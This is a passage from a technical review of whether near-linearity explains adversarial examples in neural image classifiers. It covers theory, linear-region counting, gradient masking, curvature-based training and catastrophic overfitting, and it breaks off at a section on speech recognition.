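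Depth matters more. Bartlett and colleagues show that the change in gradient between two inputs is a sum with one term for each hidden layer. Each term depends on which units switch in that layer and how strongly the layers before and after it amplify the effect. The bounds therefore get worse as layers are added, and the size of the perturbation that the theorem guarantees can grow exponentially with depth. They also show that some very deep random ReLU networks are likely to compute a nearly constant function. Such a network is nearly linear, but it has no adversarial examples because its output hardly changes with its input.

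The proofs concern networks that grow without limit. Bartlett and colleagues' proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is a constant. With C = 1 and one hidden layer, a network whose widest layer has 10,000 units would need more than 10²³¹ units in its narrowest layer. No real network meets this requirement, though the requirement probably reflects the method of proof more than how networks behave.

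Bubeck and colleagues also ran experiments on networks of ordinary size. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 units, they flipped the output for all 10,000 samples. The average step needed stayed about the same as the network grew, as the theory predicts. For small networks, the flips are weak evidence because the search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which can be longer than the input itself. An input with 50 coordinates has a length of about 7, while 20 times a gradient of length 0.7 is 14. Deeper networks gave similar results but needed more inputs and units before every output flipped.

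None of these theorems covers an LSTM, because they assume separate random weights for each layer. An unrolled recurrent network uses the same weights at every step and receives new input each time.

Geometry can also explain adversarial examples in this setting, without relying on linearity. In high dimensions, any boundary that divides a sphere into two sizeable parts passes close to almost every point on it. Montanari and Wu point out that this makes adversarial examples common but doesn't explain why one gradient step finds them so easily. So for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, near-linearity explains why FGSM succeeds better than it explains why adversarial examples exist.

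### Why random weights may mislead

A random network is easy to fool because its gradient is unrelated to the input. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the output equals ∇f(x) · x exactly. Unrelated directions are almost at right angles in high dimensions, so this product is √d times smaller than if the two were aligned. Training changes this by favoring weights that align with the images in a class, which raises the score an attacker has to overcome. The linear classifier for half-black and half-white images is an extreme case, where the alignment was so good that the classifier had no adversarial examples.

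Training can also make a network bend more sharply. In the random network with a million units, the 3,000 small changes to the gradient mostly cancelled because they pointed in unrelated directions. If they had all pointed the same way, their sum would have had a length of about 3, more than four times that of the starting gradient. Trained units aren't independent, so the changes they cause may not cancel.

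Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Bubeck and colleagues note that adversarial training can produce networks that resist one gradient step but not several, and that explaining this theoretically is still a challenge. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that some trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer are vulnerable. The proof assumes that the trained network classifies every training example correctly and that there are no more than about √d examples, where d is the number of input values. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so the limit would be about 55 examples, but the real training set has 50,000.

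Vilucchio and colleagues tested whether their theory of linear classifiers also describes a ReLU network with 256 hidden units, trained on artificial data. As overparameterization increased, attacks that ignore the true label succeeded more often, but the total error under consistent attacks (those that leave the true answer unchanged) fell because the network got better at classifying clean inputs. The linear theory predicts both trends. This gives some support to reasoning from linear models, but a network can follow the same trends without being nearly linear over the length of an attack.

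### Finding every bend on a line

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, by Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur, describes an algorithm called EXACTLINE that finds exactly where a trained ReLU network bends along the straight line between two inputs. The algorithm follows the line through the network one layer at a time.

Multiplying by weights and adding constants keeps a straight line straight, so those operations create no bends. A ReLU layer creates one wherever a unit's incoming value crosses zero. If that value is q at one end of the segment and r at the other, the crossing lies at a fraction

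−q / (r − q)

of the way along, and the algorithm keeps it if the fraction is between 0 and 1. It then cuts the line at all these crossings, sends each piece through the next layer as a separate straight segment, and repeats the process.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy network that scores loan applicants. They follow a straight line from an applicant aged 20 with an income of $30,000 to one aged 30 with an income of $50,000. Along this line, the first unit's value before the ReLU rises from −1 to 2, crossing zero a third of the way along. The second unit's value falls from 4 to −2, crossing zero two thirds of the way along. The network therefore has three linear pieces on this line, separated by the two crossings.

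Restricting the analysis to a line keeps it manageable. A network with l ReLU layers of d units each has at most on the order of d^l linear pieces along the line, whereas methods that cover the whole input space can take exponentially long. In practice, most units never switch on or off along the line, and the algorithm often finishes in seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

Counting all the regions around an input is much harder, so *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) gives an upper limit. If C units could switch inside a small ball around the input, the ball contains at most 2^C regions. The paper reports relatively few regions when the ball is small. It also counts the inputs for which C is zero, so the network is exactly linear throughout the ball. Trained networks can therefore be exactly linear very close to an input, and the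 dispute is about whether an attack stays that close.

### What attack paths cross

In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur applied EXACTLINE to MNIST and CIFAR-10 image classifiers. For each image, they drew a line to an FGSM example that the network misclassified and another of the same length in a random direction. They divided the number of linear pieces on each line by its length. They tested networks with ordinary training, networks with adversarial training using an iterative attack, and networks trained with DiffAI, which uses calculated bounds on how any allowed change to an image could affect the network's output.

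| Median ratio of linear pieces per unit of distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM line to random line, ordinary training | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| FGSM line to random line, DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 |
| FGSM line to random line, adversarial training | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary network to DiffAI network, FGSM lines | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Ordinary network to adversarially trained network, FGSM lines | 0.88 | 1.48 |

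The original images were usually many linear regions away from their adversarial examples. FGSM lines had more linear pieces than random lines in most cases, but the difference was small on MNIST. On a quarter of the MNIST lines for ordinary networks, the ratio of FGSM pieces to random pieces was 0.99 or less, and the median ratio for DiffAI networks was just below 1.

The claim that robustly trained networks have "up to" five times fewer pieces matches the upper quartile for DiffAI on CIFAR-10, which was 4.94, but the medians for DiffAI were between 2.5 and 3.4. On MNIST, adversarially trained networks typically had more pieces than ordinary ones. The paper's conclusion that adversarial training makes networks more linear therefore holds for only part of its data, though Qin and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 also support it.

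Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer regions makes a network robust, whether robustness reduces the number of regions, or whether something else causes both. A referee of *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* raised the same limitation. The third explanation is plausible for DiffAI, which trains networks to tighten calculated bounds. These bounds tend to be looser when units can switch, so the training may discourage bends whether or not they help an attacker.

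### Whether this falsifies the linear explanation

Sotoudeh and Thakur claim to have falsified the linear explanation, which they take to assume that an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region. The evidence against that assumption is conclusive for the networks they tested, but the explanation Goodfellow and colleagues gave requires only near-linearity. The 2014 plot of a maxout network's logits already showed bends between long straight stretches, and the random network with a million units shows that thousands of bends can have almost no effect on a gradient step.

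The higher count on FGSM lines isn't necessarily a problem either. FGSM steps in a direction in which many small changes add up, so it is likely to push the values inside the network further than a random step of the same length, making more units cross zero. In a linear unit with 784 equal weights, a step aligned with the weights moves the output 28 times as far as a typical random one. If the ratio in a trained network is anywhere close to that, an FGSM path with 1.4 or 1.8 times as many pieces bends much less often per unit of change in the output than a random path does.

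Another experiment in the same paper suggests that counting linear pieces exaggerates how nonlinear a network is. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed straight lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test images and calculated the exact average gradient along each one. For three networks, the lines had an average of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces, but 137 to 269 evenly spaced gradients were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact average, excluding cases that needed more than 1,000. The gradient therefore can't have changed wildly and without pattern at every bend, though large changes in opposite directions could still cancel in the average.

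Sotoudeh and Thakur recognized that requiring a single region is stricter than necessary, and also tested a weaker assumption. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in every piece of the FGSM line, giving longer pieces more weight. The gradients differed by more than 250% on average. This is much stronger evidence against linearity than the region counts, because a nearly linear network should have a difference close to zero. In the random network with 10,000 inputs, the gradient changed by only about 8%.

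If the 250% refers to the length of the difference between two gradients, a change of direction alone can't explain it, because two vectors of equal length differ by at most 200% of that length, when they point in opposite directions. The gradients further along the line must therefore often have been longer than the starting gradient. The network became more sensitive on the way to the adversarial example, so a prediction based on the first gradient could easily have been too low.

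But the change in the output depends only on the part of the gradient that lies along the attacker's step. Suppose the starting gradient g has length 1 and points along the step, and further on it becomes g + 2.5h, where h also has length 1 and is perpendicular to the step. The gradient has changed by 250%, but the output still rises exactly as predicted. The guarantee by Bubeck and colleagues no longer helps once the difference exceeds 100%, but the attack can still succeed. Every FGSM example in this comparison had fooled its network.

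The measured change also depends on which gradient is used. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, which can change greatly even if the logits are exactly linear. In logistic regression, the slope of the loss grows from 0.018 to 0.98 as the score for the correct class falls from 4 to −4. The average slope over that path differs from the starting slope by about 2,700%, even though the classifier is linear and FGSM is exact. If the 250% figure came from loss gradients, this effect could account for some of it.

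The measurements rule out exact linearity and make it doubtful that the first gradient predicts the size of the effect in these networks. They are consistent with the weaker claim that the first gradient points in a direction that raises the loss enough to change the answer. That claim is enough to explain why FGSM works, but the 2014 account also used the sum of many small products to explain why such tiny changes are enough.

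### A fairer comparison

A better test would compare the size of perturbation that linearity predicts with the size that an attack really needs. Let z be the network's logit for the correct class minus its logit for a rival class. If z were exactly linear, an attacker limited by the maximum norm would reach the boundary between the two classes at

ε_lin = z / (sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of ∇z).

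For a linear classifier, this is the same as |w · x| / (mn). One would calculate it for each rival class and compare the smallest value with the smallest ε at which a strong iterative attack succeeds.

In the earlier digit example, ε_lin was 0.13. If a deep network had the same ε_lin and an iterative attack on it needed a perturbation of 0.12, near-linearity would account for almost all of the network's vulnerability. If the attack needed only 0.02, the network's nonlinearity would be making the attack easier, and the linear explanation would leave out most of the vulnerability. A value well above 0.13 would suggest that the nonlinearity makes the network harder to attack, provided that the attack hadn't just missed a smaller perturbation that works.

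This comparison uses logits, so the curvature of the loss doesn't affect it. It also separates straightness from steepness, since a steep network has a small ε_lin whether or not the prediction is accurate. Kurakin and colleagues' results for Inception v3 suggest what the comparison might show on photographs, because their iterative attack reduced accuracy far more than FGSM did at small budgets. But they aimed the iterative attack at the least likely label and measured accuracy, so their figures can't replace a comparison for each image.

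### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers measure curvature in several ways, mostly while developing a defence or a training method. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) examines how the slope of the loss changes around an input and reports that ordinary ReLU networks develop a locally convex loss during training, which means the loss rises by more than the gradient predicts. This agrees with the 2019 finding that gradients change a lot on the way to an adversarial example. The result is evidence against a linear loss, but it doesn't rule out linear logits, because the usual training loss is a convex function of the logits and would be convex around an input even if the logits were exactly linear.

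A convex loss doesn't protect a network from FGSM. A convex function always reaches its largest value over the allowed changes at a corner, where every coordinate has moved by the full ε, and FGSM moves the input to a corner in one step. That corner may not be the one with the highest loss, since the gradient at the centre doesn't always point to it.

Researchers can also measure the straightness of the loss without computing a gradient. *SORA*, a paper on faster adversarial training, gives the formula for one such measure, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024 under the name ELLE. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, the method picks two random points xₐ and x_b within the budget, and a third point x_c between them, a fraction α of the way from xₐ to x_b. It then calculates

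( L(x_c) − (1 − α) · L(xₐ) − α · L(x_b) )².

The measure is zero if the loss is linear between the points, however steep the loss is. Rocamora and colleagues designed it as a training penalty, but it could also serve to compare trained networks. Like any measure that samples random points, it can miss the directions that attacks follow.

In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine the shape of decision boundaries in image classifiers that first pass each picture through a fixed filter modelled on the retina. To map the boundary near an image, they record how the network classifies points on a flat slice through the image, with a smoothed gradient as one axis and a random perpendicular direction as the other. In these slices, the filtered classifiers' decision boundary was highly nonlinear.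 In the space of the network's last layer, it was less curved than with other defences. The same classifier can evidently look more or less nonlinear depending on where the boundary is measured.

The results of Yue and colleagues also suggest how a misleading gradient could distort a test of linearity. Their filtered ResNet50, trained on noisy images, classified 75.7% of images correctly under FGSM and 83.1% under an iterative attack. The filtered Inception V3 showed the same pattern, with 79.4% and 85.0%. An iterative attack should do at least as much damage as FGSM with the same budget, so unless the budgets differed, these figures suggest gradient masking. A linear prediction from a masked gradient can be far off even if the network is fairly linear over the length of an attack, because the gradient is wrong at the starting point.

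### Accuracy under FGSM as a stand-in for linearity

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, the paper on "unlearnable" data, uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM as its measure of linearity and does not measure curvature. Its method uses a linear classifier to design perturbations to the training images, so that a network can learn a simple link between each perturbation and its label and ignore the original image content.

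In one test, half of the training images carried alterations meant to make the data unlearnable. FGSM with a budget of 1/255 lowered the resulting network's accuracy by 44.4 percentage points, compared with 28.0 for a network trained on clean images alone. When 90% of the images were altered, the falls were 55.2 and 20.2 points, respectively. All eight methods of making unlearnable data increased the fall in accuracy, and the paper concludes that such methods may generally work because they make networks more linear.

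Using this to support the linear explanation would be circular, because the paper takes from Goodfellow and colleagues the idea that FGSM succeeds because networks are linear. The altered data may instead have made the networks steeper, meaning that their output responds more strongly to small changes in the input. The paper reports that its method generally enlarges the singular values of the network's Jacobian, which is a direct sign of steepness and could explain the larger falls without any change in linearity.

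The measure can fail badly on exactly linear classifiers. With ε = 0.25, FGSM fools logistic regression on 3s and 7s almost every time, but it has no effect on the linear classifier for half-black and half-white images. By this measure, the first would be extremely linear and the second not linear at all.

Accuracy also can't fall below zero, so the differences shrink at larger budgets. SEP, one of the eight methods, added 9.6 points to the fall in accuracy at a budget of 1/255 but only 1.2 points at 8/255, where FGSM already fooled the comparison network on most images.

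Running an iterative attack at the same budgets would help distinguish steepness, which helps both attacks, from linearity, which should narrow the gap between them. Gradient masking can also narrow the gap by weakening the iterative attack, so one would still need to restart that attack from many random points.

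## Whether added nonlinearity protects a network

If networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, making them less linear should make them safer, and making them more linear should make them more vulnerable. Researchers have tried both changes. But higher accuracy under attack doesn't prove that a network is safer, because nonlinearity can also stop an attack from finding adversarial examples that still exist.

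### Saturating networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, started from the linear explanation. They noted that switch-like mechanisms in a biological neuron's branches limit linear summation to only roughly 10 to 100 connections. They therefore trained artificial networks whose units mostly operate on the flat parts of their activation functions, where a small change in the input should have almost no effect.

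To do this they added a penalty to the training loss,

λ · (the sum of φ(h) over all units in all layers),

where h is a unit's incoming value, φ(h) measures how far the unit is from being flat, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A ReLU unit is flat below zero, so φ(h) is max(0, h). For a sigmoid unit they used the slope, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), which is close to zero when the output is close to 0 or 1.

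On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks misclassified 1.6% to 5.6% of FGSM examples, while ordinary networks misclassified at least 94%. Clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. Iterative attacks mostly failed too. In one case, Nayebi and Ganguli tried to turn a 3 into a 7 and gave up after 30 million steps.

In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) built their own versions of two of these networks and found that FGSM had failed for numerical reasons. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

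A single sigmoid unit shows how this happens. If its input is 20, its true slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning, the output σ rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope, σ(1 − σ), is zero. Halving the gain that scales the input reduces it to 10. The output is still close to 1, at 0.99995, but the computed slope is now about 0.00005, with the correct sign.

Brendel and Bethge lowered the gain only while computing the gradient, then tested the resulting image on the original saturated network. For the ReLU network, whose final softmax had saturated, they scaled down the last layer instead.

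| Network on MNIST | Accuracy under FGSM, ordinary training | Saturated, plain FGSM | Saturated, stabilized gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, Nayebi and Ganguli | 0% | 94.4% | not tested |
| ReLU, Nayebi and Ganguli | 0.4% | 94.6% | not tested |
| Sigmoid, Brendel and Bethge | 2.5% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, Brendel and Bethge | 0.2% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge call the necessary reduction in gain modest, but in their plot FGSM became highly successful on the sigmoid network only at gains below about a thousandth. At that gain, a sigmoid is close to a straight line unless its input is in the thousands. The attack direction therefore probably came from a nearly linear version of the network, yet it still fooled the saturated one. If so, the saturated network still had the old weakness, but its gradient no longer revealed it.

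They didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they couldn't be sure the same attack would work on the original networks. They also didn't repeat the long iterative attacks. Nayebi and Ganguli report that the image kept changing during the 30 million steps, so the gradient in that run can't have been zero throughout, although rounding errors could have made its direction useless.

Saturated networks also had an unusual spread of weights, with many close to zero and a few very large. Nayebi and Ganguli show that such weights can protect even a linear classifier, because they have a smaller sum of absolute values for a given Euclidean length, and an attack under the maximum norm exploits that sum. So even if their networks were somewhat more robust, the reason may have been the weights rather than the nonlinearity.

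### Gradient masking and how to get around it

Saturated networks mask their gradients because the computed values are mostly zero, so an attack that follows them leaves the input unchanged. Masking can also occur when the gradient is accurate at the starting point but changes direction a short distance away, because the first step may lead to a harmless input and later steps may get stuck. In both cases the model keeps giving the right answer, and an evaluator who tries no other kind of attack will record it as robust even if there is an adversarial example nearby.

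Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, using perturbations no larger than each defence claimed to withstand.

Some of the defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues ran the real model on the forward pass, but on the backward pass they replaced that step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For example, if a defence cleans up an image before classifying it, the cleaned image is close to the original, so an attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many attack iterations.

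Other defences used randomness, such as stochastic activation pruning, which switches off randomly chosen units each time the network runs. Its designers had tested it against only a single gradient step. A gradient computed for one random choice of units is unreliable for the next, so Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each of many steps. Their attack lowered the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with a maximum perturbation of 0.031, or about 8/255.

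They also describe defences that repeatedly feed the output of one computation into the next. When unrolled, such a loop is an extremely deep network, and its gradients can vanish or explode. A recurrent network is also extremely deep when unrolled, so an attack on one could fail for the same reason.

Thermometer encoding is the most relevant of the nine defenses because Jacob Buckman and colleagues designed it to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a row of digits, one for each threshold the value might exceed. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump in the encoding with a ramp when computing gradients, and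 their attack reduced accuracy to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. The combination was less robust than adversarial training alone, which had kept accuracy at about 47%.

The linear explanation may explain why the encoding didn't help. Suppose pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A shift of 0.031 moves about 31% of them across one of the ten thresholds, and each crossing has the effect of a shift of 0.1 if the network gives all the digits equal weight, so the average effect is still 0.031 per pixel. Rounding makes the effect on each pixel either 0 or 0.1, but over thousands of pixels the total is about the same as without the encoding.

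Rounding works better when few pixels lie near a threshold, as on MNIST, where most are almost black or white. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) concludes that rounding is unlikely to protect CIFAR-10 classifiers. Coarser rounding can remove larger perturbations, but it can also turn images with different labels into the same image, which lowers accuracy.

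Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masking. One is that a single-step attack beats an iterative one, as FGSM did on the retina-inspired classifiers of Yue and colleagues. Another is that an attacker without access to the gradient does better than one who has it. A third is that accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a network is robust.

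### Training that makes networks straighter

The two defences of the nine that didn't rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced the single-step version in 2014, with the training loss

½ · L(x) + ½ · L(x + ε · sign(∇L(x))).

Adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error under FGSM on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made for a network without this training caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than examples made for it directly. By the later criteria this is a mild warning sign, because an attacker with access to the network's own gradient should have done at least as well as one without it.

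Training against iterative attacks makes a network more robust, and it also makes the loss more linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured this with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its eigenvalues give the curvature, or how fast the slope changes, along a set of perpendicular directions. After 20 rounds of extra training on adversarial examples, the largest eigenvalues for a CIFAR-10 classifier were far smaller.

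The gap in accuracy between simple and complicated attacks also shrank. With a budget of 4/255, the original network was 38.0% accurate under FGSM and 0.2% accurate under a 20-step attack. After the extra training, it was 61.0% and 56.9% accurate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that, paradoxically, the robust network is in one sense easier to attack, because a simple attack does almost as much damage as a complicated one.

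To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they fine-tuned ordinary networks without any adversarial examples and penalized curvature instead:

‖ ∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x) ‖².

Here z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1, and h is the step length. The penalty is zero if the gradient is the same before and after the step. The penalty uses this direction because the loss curves strongly along it.

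This method, called CURE, raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255 from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger network reached 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from about 95% to between 81% and 83%. The larger network trained with CURE still had an accuracy of 41.1% under a 100-step attack and 44.5% under an attack that doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking probably explains little of the improvement.

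Qin and colleagues went further with local linearity regularization (LLR), published in 2019, which minimizes

L(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · | δ · ∇L(x) |.

The second term penalizes the linearization error, and the third penalizes the slope in the direction δ where that error is largest. Finding δ takes an iterative search, but with far fewer steps than adversarial training needs. Qin and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

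| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1 step | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, 2 steps | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, 4 steps | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| Adversarial, 16 steps | 86.8% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial, smooth activation | 85.1% | 48.8% |
| CURE, smooth activation | 84.3% | 45.4% |
| LLR, smooth activation | 86.8% | 51.1% |

The first four rows are for a slightly wider network than the last three. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and trained in 7 hours instead of 36. With a budget of 16/255 the two were about equal, at 6.1% and 6.3%, and Qin and colleagues suspect that changes of that size are perceptible.

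In another test they set μ to zero, so the training objective included only the ordinary loss and the term rewarding straightness. With a two-step search, the network kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, while a network trained adversarially with two steps kept none.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their result as contradicting the claim that networks are too linear. It does rule out the prediction that a straighter loss always makes a network more vulnerable, but neither method holds the slope fixed while changing the curvature. A loss that is low and nearly straight can't also be steep, so training for straightness also makes the loss less steep.

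Logistic regression is an example, since its score is exactly linear for any weights w. In the earlier case, where a step lowers the score for the correct class from 4 to −4, the CURE penalty is 0.93 · ‖w‖². If a weight vector of the same length but a different direction limits the drop to 4 to 3, the penalty is about a thousand times smaller. The penalty would therefore favour the second classifier, which is more robust even though both are equally linear.

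### Catastrophic overfitting

The networks trained with one or two attack steps scored 0% because their loss had become extremely nonlinear. Eric Wong and colleagues coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for the sudden loss of robustness that can occur during FGSM training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) followed one case closely.

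Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against FGSM with a budget of 8/255. For about 22 epochs, FGSM was almost as damaging as an iterative attack, and the average loss under the iterative attack was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then, around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under the iterative attack dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

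FGSM training only penalizes high loss at the point where FGSM lands. A network can lower that loss by keeping its loss low under all small input changes, or by curving its loss surface so that the gradient leads FGSM to a harmless point. After the 23rd pass, this network had done the latter. Someone who tested it only with FGSM would have thought it had become twice as robust.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending with gradient alignment, the average of

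cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ),

where η is a random change within the budget. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It fell sharply when catastrophic overfitting set in. For logistic regression the alignment is exactly 1, because every loss gradient points along the same weight vector even though the loss itself is curved. On this point it is a better guide than the linearization error of the loss to the kind of linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind. It ignores how steep the loss is, so a vulnerable linear classifier and a safe one get the same score.

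Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point, and suggested that this worked by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that idea by training against an iterative attack but always moving its perturbations to a corner of the allowed set, where every pixel has changed by the full budget. Accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for the usual iterative training, so variety made no difference.

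They argue that the random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, which keeps the linear approximation accurate. With a budget of 8/255, the recommended random start gives perturbations about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with that smaller step and no randomness gave 45.4% accuracy under an iterative attack, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with a full 8/255 step without randomness. In all three cases they stopped training early to avoid the collapse. The random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy was again zero.

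Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that rewards gradient alignment within the budget. They report that with GradAlign, FGSM training no longer collapsed at larger budgets and came close to the robustness of training with a ten-step attack. They also found that catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a network with one convolutional layer, where a single filter can be enough to make the loss highly nonlinear near an input.

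Researchers were still working on fast adversarial training in 2025 and 2026. *SORA* describes the ELLE penalty, which encourages the loss to be locally linear and takes less computation than some alternatives.

### Slope and curvature together

A function with two adjustable numbers shows why straightness can go with either robustness or vulnerability. Let u be the change an attacker makes to an input, and let

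s(u) = −1 + g · u + ½ · ν · u²

be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The model errs when s is above zero. The slope at the original input is g, and the curvature is ν (nu).

| Shape of s | g | ν | Smallest harmful change predicted by the gradient | Smallest harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle and straight | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Steep and straight | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
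| Gentle at first, bending upwards | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Steep at first, bending downwards | 10 | −60 | 0.1 | none |

Both straight functions are exactly linear, but with a budget of 0.2 only the gentle one is safe. Goodfellow and colleagues described the steep case. The function that bends upwards is almost as vulnerable as the steep one, although measuring only the gradient would make it look as safe as the gentle one.

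FGSM would still fool the model with the upward bend, because u is the only input and a full step in either direction is enough. It fails if the curvature belongs to a second input v:

s(u, v) = −1 + 0.1 · u + 50 · v².

At the original input, v = 0 and the slope with respect to v is zero, so FGSM changes only u and s rises to −0.98. An iterative attack from the same point never changes v either, even though a change of 0.15 in v makes s positive. An iterative attack that starts from a random point is likely to find this weakness, because the slope with respect to v is zero only at v = 0.

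Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove a general version of the upward case, writing c for the rise in loss needed to change the answer and treating the loss as quadratic. If the gradient has length g and the greatest curvature in any direction is ν, the smallest harmful change has a Euclidean length of at least

(g / ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc / g²) − 1 ).

This minimum shrinks as either g or ν grows. With g = 0.1, ν = 100 and c = 1, it is 0.14, as shown in the table. But the theorem assumes that the greatest curvature isn't negative, so it doesn't cover a function that bends downwards in every direction.

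The linear explanation implies that nonlinearity can protect a network if it bends downward, so that the wrong class's advantage grows at first but levels off before it changes the answer as the perturbation grows. RBF units were an early attempt at this, and Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated units had a similar purpose. The replies to the saturated networks and to thermometer encoding show that a designer who aims for this can easily end up with a function that only looks flat, but they don't show that the goal is impossible.

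### Experiments that vary linearity

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to test linearity as a cause by varying it alone. They trained small ReLU networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, and treated networks with smaller weights as less linear. They then attacked each network with FGSM at a range of perturbation budgets.

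The accuracy curves for the different networks kept crossing, so no amount of weight decay consistently gave higher accuracy. Li and colleagues describe the result in their talk slides as "not conclusive at the accuracy level". The confidence curves were clearly separated, and they conclude that linearity is related to the high confidence of wrong answers.

But weight decay changes a ReLU network's slopes while leaving it piecewise linear. If every weight in a ReLU network without bias terms shrinks by the same factor, adversarial examples stay exactly as close as before, as they do for a linear classifier, but the softmax gives less extreme probabilities. Shrinking the weights should therefore lower confidence without clearly changing accuracy, whether or not linearity causes adversarial examples.

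In their second experiment, they replaced the softmax, which forces the class probabilities to add up to 1, with a separate sigmoid output for each class. Confidence under attack fell, as they had predicted. Accuracy held up better at attack budgets below about 0.1 and worse above that.

In a third experiment, Li and colleagues changed both factors at once. They replaced the network's last layer with units that respond to the distance from stored patterns, much like RBF units, and whose outputs needn't add up to 1. As the budget grew, these networks settled at a clearly higher accuracy than ordinary ones, and their confidence kept falling. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that linearity and the constraint on the outputs do more harm together than either does alone.

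The result has the same weakness as the early evidence for saturated networks. These units are almost flat far from their stored patterns, so their gradients can be tiny, and Li and colleagues tested them only with FGSM, which relies on gradients. They chose a weak attack on purpose because a strong one might have hidden the differences between networks. That is reasonable for comparing networks with equally useful gradients, but here the change in design may have affected the gradients as well as the robustness. An iterative attack with random starts, or one that used no gradients, would have helped to separate these two effects.

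Li and colleagues also trained one architecture, ResNet-50, on three image datasets with 11 classes each. The classes were editing styles applied to the same photographs in the first dataset and ordinary ImageNet categories in the second. In the third, each class consisted of random pixels within a band of brightness. Under FGSM, the network trained on styles was the least robust and the one trained on brightness bands the most, which matches how far apart the classes lie relative to the spread within each class. When the researchers made the brightness bands overlap, robustness fell. They conclude that the geometry of the data is a more direct cause of adversarial examples than the factors that mainly raise confidence.

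## Single-step and iterative attacks on speech recognition

Carlini and Wagner attacked a speech recognizer in 2018. A single gradient step failed to produce the phrase they wanted, but an attack of up to 5,000 steps always produced it. They supposed that the MFCCs and the LSTM caused the single step to fail. Whether that explanation is right, and whether the failure is evidence against linearity, depends on what the single step had to achieve and on everything between the sound and the transcription.

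### From a waveform to a transcription

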